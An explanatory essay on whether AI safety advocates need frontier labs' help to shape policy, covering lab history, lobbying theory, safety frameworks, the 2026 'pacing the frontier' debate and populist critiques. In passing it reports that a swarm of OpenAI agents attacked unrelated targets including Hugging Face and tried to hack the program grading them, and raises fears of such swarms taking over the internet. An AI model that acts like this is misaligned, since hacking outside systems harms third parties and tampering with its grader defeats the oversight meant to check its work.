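# Does the AI safety community need the AI labs' cooperation to shape policy?

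## The safety community, the labs and the question between them

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, donors, government officials and company employees who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of its members want governments to regulate the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs employ many of the people who study AI safety, and they hold models and internal findings that nobody else can see. People in the community therefore disagree about whether they can get good AI policy without the labs' help, and about what they give up to get that help.

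### Who belongs to the community

"Lab" is an odd word for firms of this size. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that they are businesses with profit motives and deep ties to the world's wealthiest corporations. The word fitted better before ChatGPT, when DeepMind and OpenAI gave their staff more room for research that wasn't aimed at a product.

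Safety staff at the labs are also part of the safety community. Outside the companies, much of the research happens at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago, wants development of the most advanced systems to stop. Universities do less safety research, largely because of cost. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the nonprofits' money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced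 AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

People move easily between the labs, nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and then headed safety at the US government's AI institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records that the British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, another prominent safety researcher. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on earlier fieldwork, describes a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has a large influence on policy for its size.

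The AI safety community is only one of the groups that argue over AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, counts six. In the September edition, Gage warns that these groups use the same word for different things. "Safety" can mean preventing human extinction, preventing discrimination, or protecting children. To many technology investors, it is a cover for regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the industry it should restrain. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that the simplest definition would include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, but that people in the field tend to describe their goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophe. This narrower goal ties the community to the labs, because the labs build the systems it fears.

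### How people worried about AI came to build it

Movements that want to restrain an industry rarely start its leading firms, but the AI safety community did. In 2022, Scott Alexander compared this on his blog Astral Codex Ten to oil companies and environmentalists going to the same parties.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in Britain in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. The founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy the company, the founders set two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's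 technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do whatever a human brain can do. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, and DeepMind went to Google, which had offered $650 million.

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, and the sale left him with no say in it. In late 2015 he and Sam Altman helped to start OpenAI, a nonprofit with the stated mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. Safety donors later funded it too. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains a grant of $30 million over three years, which gave the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation took no equity and said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership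 rather than the money. It also disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Anthropic grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI formed a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft, a deal that Dario Amodei thought too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. About 15 of them set up Anthropic in 2021, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. That May Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-time donor to AI risk work, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried as the lead investor in its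 second round, of $580 million. He was then a large donor to effective altruist causes, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later in 2022. In 2023 Amazon and Google put in $6 billion between them, more than eight times the two earlier rounds together. The early safety money that helped start the company was soon a small part of its funding.

These ties gave the safety community access to the labs but much less control over them. DeepMind's ethics board first met in August 2015, but by then Google owned the company outright. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because it no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors objected, employees threatened to leave with him, and within five days the board agreed to bring him back.

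The founders' motives are still in dispute. Metz and colleagues find it paradoxical that the people who voice the greatest fear of AI have been so eager to build it and profit from it. Suleyman saw no contradiction, because he thought the aim was to reduce the technology's downsides, not to halt it. The ties between the safety community and the labs probably matter more for policy than the founders' motives do. These ties help explain why advocates can get a hearing inside the labs, and why outsiders are suspicious of advocates who get one.

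### What "shaping policy" and "cooperation" cover

Political scientists often divide policymaking into stages. *The six supposed stages of ‘the policy cycle’* (Milan, 2014) reproduces a list that Norman Vig and Michael Kraft drew up in 1984 for environmental policy, running from agenda-setting to the revision or end of a policy. Four stages are enough for AI: getting an issue onto the agenda, drafting a rule, passing it, and enforcing it. Enforcement here includes later evaluating and revising the rule.

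An issue gets onto the agenda when officials come to see it as a problem that needs action. Protests, press coverage and paid campaigns can all bring that about without a lab's permission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects to produce online content about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Drafting a law is more technical, because somebody has to decide which models it covers, which tests a developer must run and what the developer must report. People who have never seen an unreleased model may choose badly. Lobbying and campaign money matter more when passing a bill, because that takes votes and a signature. Enforcement needs officials who can examine a model and judge a company's answers about it, which is one reason it matters that governments have hired people like Christiano and Irving.

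At each stage a lab can give or withhold four things:

- Access and information, such as a model before its release, internal test results, or time with the staff who built it.
- Money, for research or for politics. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates who favour binding rules for frontier labs.
- Public support for a measure, such as an endorsement or an executive's testimony.
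- Silence where it could oppose. A company that dislikes a bill may still decide not to fight it, and advocates may never learn how close it came to doing so.

The labs do not act together. Anthropic paid for one side of the 2026 campaign, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the other, a network called Leading the Future. Gage describes the network as opposing heavy regulation and wanting a single federal law to override state laws. It works mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. "The labs' cooperation" can therefore mean one lab's help against money from another lab's president, and the claim that advocates need a lab on their side is much weaker than the claim that they need all of them.

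### Necessary, helpful or harmful

Debates tend to conflate three claims: that the community cannot shape policy without the labs, that the labs' cooperation improves its chances, and that relying on them does harm. All three could be true at once, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

The strongest claim is that the labs' cooperation is necessary. It is also the easiest to refute, since one important law passed over the opposition of every major lab would disprove it, at least for passing laws. Cooperation might still be necessary for enforcement, because an agency cannot check a model without access to it, unless the law compels the company to give access. Open Philanthropy came close to claiming necessity in 2017, when it thought that leading AI developers would probably be "essential" for shaping policy discussions once transformative AI looked near. If such AI came early, it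 expected OpenAI to have far more influence on events than organisations that work only on reducing risk.

To show that cooperation helps, one must compare how bills with a lab's backing fared against similar bills without it. A bill's passage with a lab's support is not enough evidence, because the company may have endorsed a bill that was going to pass anyway, or may have endorsed it only after the sponsors removed the parts it disliked.

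By cooperating with the labs, advocates may lose the freedom to criticise them and the confidence of officials and voters who want to know whose interests the advocates serve. In a footnote about its own grantees, Open Philanthropy wrote that an organisation that gets a large share of its funding from one source may come to depend on that source and answer mainly to it. The same logic applies to a nonprofit that relies on a lab's money or access. (OpenAI's staff reviewed the page with that footnote before the foundation published it.) Opponents already use such ties against the safety community. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump call the community "doomers" and accuse it of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic, a company in which the movement was an early investor. Whether the accusation is fair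 depends on the rules in question, but the movement's part in the founding history left it open to the charge.

### With or against the labs, in private or in public

Advocates face two choices that are easy to confuse. They can work with the labs or against them, and they can work privately with officials and executives or publicly through voters and the press. Every combination occurs. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week as a board member, which was private work with a lab. The Public First network uses a lab's money to appeal to voters. A nonprofit lawyer who helps a legislator's staff write a bill that every lab dislikes is working privately against the labs. Protesters publicly opposed a lab when they picketed Google DeepMind's London headquarters in May 2023. In the same week, as Fortune (2023) reported, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits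 were collaborating on protocols for AI safety.

Keeping the choices apart matters when interpreting the evidence. A public campaign that wins votes for AI rules is evidence for going to the public, but it is evidence for independence from the labs only if no lab paid for the campaign.

*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a continuing argument in the safety community over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the developers who seem most responsible in the lead. Gage places MIRI on one side of the split and Coefficient Giving and Anthropic on the other, with Anthropic the main point of contention.

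### From 2022 to 2026

The argument has grown sharper because the politics changed so quickly. In 2022, few politicians thought about catastrophic risk from AI.

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a subject of general conversation.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
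- 2023–2024: A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI", which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines for signs of industry influence on early thinking about AI law.
- November 2023: The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes.
- July 2025: The Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject.
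- December 2025: An executive order created a federal task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- September 2026: AI industry political committees and nonprofits had raised more than $185 million for the midterm elections, by Gage's count.
- November 2026: In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, although Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more of them cited concerns such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the Democrats' victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely.

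## The case that policy influence needs the labs' cooperation

Scott Alexander argued for working with the labs in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. Readers kept asking him why people who thought advanced AI might end the world didn't fight the companies building it, the way environmentalists fight oil companies. He answered that the safety community and the labs had "a sort of alliance", and that the argument for breaking it was "pretty slim, actually".

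Alexander was writing about slowing AI down, but most of his reasons apply to any policy the labs might resent. He wrote before ChatGPT, and some of his reasons hold up better today than others.

### What the labs could take away

Two of the largest AI safety teams in 2022 were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander thought they did good work, and that the companies gave them good funding and access to the latest models because the companies liked AI safety. A community that fought the labs might lose all of this. It would probably lose influence over policy too, since officials want advice from people who know how the newest systems behave, and few people outside the labs could examine those systems before release.

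One objection is that labs have their own reasons to keep safety staff, because a model that ignores instructions or helps criminals is a bad product. Good relations with the community also do little to protect a safety team when a company's priorities change. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team the following May, after an internal dispute rather than an outside campaign.

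Defenders of cooperation can reply that labs have a commercial reason to do only some kinds of safety work. A company can sell a reliable chatbot without studying whether future models might deceive their overseers or sharing its findings with outsiders. Both depend on goodwill, so a lab could stop doing either. The reply is reasonable, but it supports a narrower claim than Alexander's. The narrower claim is that hostility would put the labs' openness and long-term research at risk, rather than all their safety work.

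The premise also rested on the companies' situation in 2022, when AI products earned little. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would really restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The labs may sincerely like safety research, but they now have far larger financial interests that compete with it.

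### Who would gain from a campaign against the labs

Alexander argued that a shaming campaign like the climate movement's would do the most harm to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because their leaders and staff took safety arguments seriously and so could be shamed. If those companies slowed down, or their employees quit, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. Using dates he admitted were made up, he asked whether people would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048.

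On those dates, a campaign allows four more years of safety research, but the results go to a company less willing to use them. The trade-off improves as the delay gets longer. Alexander granted that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might produce safety methods so good that even sceptics would adopt them.

The argument works against shaming companies but much less well against regulating them, because a law binds careless firms as well as careful ones. Alexander knew this, and his main worry about regulation was that American rules do not bind China. Amodei still shares that worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

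An agreement with China would remove much of the difficulty. Alexander thought one sounded very hard to reach, but when policy specialists asked him whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, he conceded that it wasn't. The outlook in late 2026 is poor, because Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). American voters seem less worried about the race than their leaders are. In recent polling, 60% said the US should slow AI development to make it safe even if China got ahead (cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026).

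Alexander's premise also depended on outsiders being able to tell the careful labs from the careless ones, which was easier in 2022. Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. And Anthropic, the lab with perhaps the strongest reputation for caution, is now winning the race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and is no longer a small firm that a campaign might force out of it.

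### Whether AI researchers would become enemies

The safety community recruits from the wider population of AI researchers. In 2022 most of these researchers were students, academics or open-source programmers, and Alexander thought they were neutral or mildly positive about safety. He feared that an all-out effort to stop AI research would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as people out to destroy their way of life.

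This premise has held up worst. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some lab researchers want to go further. Hashim and colleagues quote Dan Selsam, who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, as warning that a more careful pace would not be enough to limit the long-term risk.

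A defender of the premise could say that the signatories are a self-selected minority, and that people who ask the government for a way to slow AI may still resent a campaign that treats their employer as a villain. The letter also provides no evidence about the students and academics Alexander had in mind. Still, it shows that a researcher can favour slowing AI without feeling like a traitor to the field, which was hard to know in 2022.

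### Rules the companies can live with

Alexander's remaining reason, the one most directly about policy, is that companies that help to write a rule are less likely to fight it. He pointed to the American drug industry, whose largest firms can afford the lawyers and lobbyists that heavy regulation requires and use that regulation to crush smaller competitors. He thought a rule that let only three big companies research human-level AI, slowly and carefully, would satisfy the safety community and "delight" the companies. Alexander called this the "company-approved regulatory capture" route. As someone with libertarian sympathies, he hated it but was willing to accept it.

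Political science offers a less cynical reason to want companies involved. Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be odd if lobbying meant changing minds or buying votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that legislators lack the time and staff to pursue most of their goals. Lobbyists supply information about policy, intelligence about other politicians' intentions, and labour. Their help makes it easier for legislators to pursue goals they already have, without changing what they want.

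Suppose a senator's office would need 100 hours of staff work to draft a testing rule for AI models and has only 50 to spare. A lobbyist who brings a draft, a technical memo and a count of likely votes might cut the work to 40 hours. The senator's opinions haven't changed, but the office now has enough time to draft the rule. A colleague who never wanted the rule has no use for the help. Hall and Deardorff compared the help to a matching grant, because it is worth something only when the legislator puts in effort too.

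For AI, the labs hold much of the information that is hard to get. Only a lab knows how its unreleased model did in tests for dangerous abilities, or how often its agents misbehaved during training. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark warned that ordinary regulation might work less well for AI because developers knew so much more than regulators and the technology moved so fast. That speed makes the labs' information even more valuable, since what outsiders know goes out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

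Hall and Deardorff's theory only partly supports the claim that advocates need the labs. Nonprofits can also draft bills and count votes, but they can't supply confidential information, so the labs are hard to replace only where a rule depends on it. Labs also have no reason to help with goals they don't share. A senator who wants a testing standard may get help from a lab's engineers, but one who wants labs to pay for the damage their models cause probably won't. Congress could end up writing the AI laws that labs are willing to help with, even if no legislator acts corruptly.

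Events in 2026 fit this pattern, in which companies with something to offer get access to policymakers. According to the consultancy EY, the Trump administration shelved one draft of an executive order on AI after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation. In August the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through its framework for testing AI models but would not publish it, so almost no one else could read it. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, describes critics' fears that officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wanted the work moved to a civilian agency where people could see and question it.

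### How voluntary frameworks became legal duties

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that labs' cooperation can lead to law. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. California made the practice law in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

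Voluntary practice helps legislators rebut the complaint that a rule is unworkable. If several leading companies already publish frameworks, their lobbyists can't easily say that publishing one is impossible. Drafters also have working examples to copy, which is a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense even if no lobbyist meets with them.

A lab that has adopted a costly practice also benefits from a law requiring it, because its competitors must then bear the same cost. Askell and her co-authors cited the EU's ban on lead solder. Since every manufacturer had to comply to sell in Europe, a company lost nothing to rivals by switching. Without such a law, they wrote, a developer that would rather be careful may still rush for fear that others will get to market first.

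Amodei believes competition can also spread good practice before any law exists, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this account of his own company's influence, but labs do compete hard for a small number of researchers.

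The federal government has since followed a similar path. In May 2026, several developers agreed to give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. EY notes that an executive order formalized pre-release review the next month. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, described much the same sequence to Roll Call in September: bring the industry together, find out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate within, and perhaps add certification.

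Critics of this route argue, with good reason, that it requires little more than what the labs already do. SB 53 largely lets each developer decide which thresholds of danger count. Supporters can answer that a legal duty still matters, because a company can no longer quietly drop its framework when business gets difficult, and a legislature can tighten a law it has already passed. That answer is fair, but it depends on legislators returning to the subject.

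The idea for these frameworks started outside the labs. Anthropic credited the nonprofit now called METR with originating the approach when it published its own policy. The labs adopted the idea and showed that a company could do so and stay in business. That contribution was real and perhaps necessary, but it makes the frameworks a joint achievement and doesn't prove that nonprofits follow the labs' lead.

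### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In March 2023 a nonprofit's open letter asked labs to pause, but they carried on. In September 2026 the head of a leading lab called for a slowdown, and within days the heads of two rival labs had agreed and the President had attacked the idea. People who think advocates need the labs see this contrast as the best recent illustration of who can influence the policy agenda.

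Amodei gave two reasons for the call. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

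His plan has three steps. First, labs would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states.

The middle step shows that the labs need the government too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that agreements between competitors to restrict output are suspect under US antitrust law, and that even a mistaken fear of prosecution may stop labs from cooperating on safety. A lab can slow down alone without permission, but it may need a change in the law, or at least official guidance, before it can agree with a rival that both will slow down.

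Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed, though he added that pacing did not mean stopping. Hashim and colleagues record that officials were far less receptive. Trump called the talk of danger a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. His adviser David Sacks told the labs to slow down if they were frightened and to stop demanding their preferred regulations as a condition, which he said would look like blackmail. If they did not slow down on their own, he would see the whole thing as "another bid for regulatory capture". Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. Barack Obama took the warnings seriously but thought voluntary standards from a handful of companies would not be enough.

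In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House while Democrats pressed for action, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). When asked about the prospects for action, Republican Senator Rick Scott listed other things Congress had failed to do, starting with election security and the budget.

Just over two weeks after the essay, Trump hosted the companies' leaders at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with him. Basu reports that it asks for four layers of checks on each company, including review by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility,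 while Basu summarized the terms as saying that the labs should press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

The idea of using outside evaluators went from one company's promise to a document signed by the President in about seventeen days. No nonprofit has done anything comparable in that time. The document says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", which is how safety frameworks became binding in California. But Johnson left the same meeting praising the industry's statement of principles and did not commit to any legislation. Roll Call reports that earlier that day the Republican senator Ted Cruz had blocked a Democratic bill with compulsory standards. A voluntary promise can become the basis for a law, but it can also give politicians a reason not to pass one, as seems to have happened in September.

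Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's main criticism, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. Amodei does ask governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other frontier labs, so he and Karpf may disagree less about the goal than about whether a lab's leader should define it. Karpf doubts that one should, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

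Others question the labs' motive. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the labs may want a slowdown because they are burning through their investors' money. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the share sale. A nonprofit with nothing to sell would not have faced that complaint.

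It is also hard to say how much of the autumn's politics Amodei caused. His title echoes the employees' letter of July. The week before the essay drew its first responses from Washington, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hacking. Officials were already under pressure from incidents, employees and voters, and the essay may have given them an occasion to respond to a problem they could no longer ignore. Alexander predicted in 2022 that things would get "really crazy" before AI threatened human existence, and that the constituency for slowing it might then grow to include organised labour, anti-tech conservatives and civil libertarians. When he wrote, that constituency barely existed, and the labs were the safety community's only powerful allies.

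In November Amodei followed up with principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He also listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and hoped to formalise later. He welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents, a small move towards his third step. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), though sympathetic, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

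## The case that policy influence comes from independence

The accord that the labs signed with Trump in September 2026 did not bind them to anything. This does not surprise people who want the safety community to stay independent of the labs, because they expect the companies to help with policy only until doing so goes against their interests. After that, they think, influence has to come from voters, officials and organisations that don't depend on the labs.

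### Labs as ordinary companies

The most systematic version of this view appeared in July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the safety community's discussion sites. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* argues that computing power is so expensive that only large technology companies and a few big investors can keep a lab at the frontier, and those backers want a return. If Microsoft had serious reason to think that a lab might shelve a model worth billions out of altruism, it would do better to put its money and chips into a less scrupulous competitor. The founders' sincerity therefore matters little, because a lab that stops pursuing profit loses its funding, falls behind, and is replaced by a more commercial one.

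Proponents' main example is the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board at the time, yet within hours it came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing power. Proponents take this as proof that the board had never mattered much.

If labs are ordinary companies, their policy teams are lobbyists. Many people in AI safety regard leaving a nonprofit to lobby for the companies it criticises as a good career step, though in most industries it would count as changing sides. The company's interests can prevail even if everyone on the policy team is honest, because staff may avoid ideas that would annoy their employer in order to keep their salaries, their shares and their chance to influence the company from within. When these respected specialists put forward proposals that suit the business, officials scrutinise the proposals less than they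 would an oil company's.

The paper also objects to turning safety frameworks into law. A framework binds nobody until someone has the power to check compliance and stop a release, and only a legislature can grant that power. Codifying a framework therefore means passing a safety law, but starting from an outline the companies like. Companies have reason to offer mechanisms that they can evade or that burden smaller competitors. In return, legislators get the industry's consent, and the paper questions why they should need it. It also raised the concern that public promises would make officials think the problem was under control, as may have happened with the September accord.

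They are partly right, since California's SB 53 gives developers latitude. But METR came up with the idea of a framework, so a legislator who starts from one is not starting only from the industry's wishes.

This criticism does not extend to technical safety work. Companies want reliable products, so research that makes a model more predictable usually serves both them and the public. Company and public interests diverge when an outside body tries to compel a company to do something. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* describes a similar split within OpenAI, where safety researchers often published reports on the risks of AI while the policy unit lobbied against SB 53, saying it preferred uniform federal rules.

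One reader, who worked for an organisation that promotes self-governance by AI companies, replied that companies often forgo profit out of habit, error or their employees' values, or because they are too entrenched to be punished for it. The reader cited OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, but OpenAI dropped that cap in 2025, so the example now supports the opposing view. The reader's better argument was that breaking a published promise hurts a company's business. Customers and recruits trust the company less, and investors may sue if the promise misled them. Even a company that cares only about profit might therefore keep a safety promise for years.

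The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* argues that profit and principle usually coincide, but predicts that profit will win every time they conflict. It also argues that companies pursue returns only "up to the limits set by law". If this is right, advocates have more to gain from changing the law than from improving a company's internal principles.

### Rules strong enough to matter

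The populist left makes a blunter argument. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, states it best for a safety audience. The writer managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, which *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions. The group set out to counter more than $100 million of Silicon Valley money.

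In the post, themayadecline argues that any rule that meaningfully lowers the risk of catastrophe, such as a pause on frontier models or a ban on superintelligence, will also lower the labs' profits. Companies exist to raise profits, and Anthropic has the same incentive as any other large corporation now that it has sold shares to the public. On this view, no frontier lab will be an ally when substantial limits on its power are being decided. themayadecline also dismisses the contrast between a good Anthropic and a bad OpenAI as largely branding, notes that OpenAI once presented itself as the good lab, and calls a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 "milquetoast".

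The post also treats the first law as the start of a decades-long struggle, in which the movement needs allies whose interests won't change when the next bill is tougher. It finds them among people angry about lost jobs, denied health benefits and chatbots in schools, since laws on those harms would cost the same companies money. Gage, who calls this faction the AI Populists, says they ask who has power rather than what AI is. They regard more immediate harms as real grievances and as a way to recruit people to broader demands about concentrated wealth. They push mainly for moratoriums on data centres, though some of them think this is the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation.

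Some in this camp also don't want effective altruists to lead. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should lead instead.

The populist argument is weakest where it infers that labs will certainly oppose any rule that reduces their profits. A rule that costs a whole industry money can still help one firm if its rivals lose more. Amodei has asked for compulsory evaluators and a speed limit, both of which would constrain Anthropic. A populist can answer that a speed limit favors whoever is already ahead, which may be true. But if every rule that a lab supports counts as too weak or too self-serving, no evidence could ever count against the argument. A fair test would specify the strong rules before checking which companies support them. The argument also leaves out the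 possibility that a lab will stay silent on a bill it won't support, which may be enough to let the bill pass.

### Why public attention helps the weaker side

Populists want to make AI a bigger public issue because they expect companies to lose influence when voters are watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper gave an influential explanation of why this might work. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes (*Quiet politics*, 2011, a review of the book).

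Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern takeovers. Political parties therefore gain little by taking a position, and legislators defer to the people who seem to understand the rules, who are mostly managers. Culpepper traced the managers' influence to this deference and to their skill at lobbying, and thought campaign donations mattered less. Political scientists call the attention an issue gets from voters and the press its salience. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of the book, Culpepper summarized his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

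Culpepper contrasted this with executive pay in another chapter, *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*. Voters have strong opinions about what bosses earn, so politicians have a reason to get involved. A decade later, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he cited research on Switzerland, where business groups united against ballot initiatives on pay and immigration and lost both votes. He wrote that groups with less money could win where they drew press coverage to an issue, because governments respond to voters only when they think voters are paying attention.

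AI has become a much more prominent public issue since 2022. The clearest sign is that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 went against the industry, by Gage's count. However, those voters were deciding about land, power and water near their homes, not about how developers should test models for deception.

AI gets a lot of public attention, but the clause that decides which models a law covers is about as obscure as takeover rules. Culpepper stressed that the public can attend to only a few things at once. If his theory is right, we would expect independent advocates to do well on whether there is a law at all and much worse on its definitions, its exemptions and the guidance an agency writes two years later.

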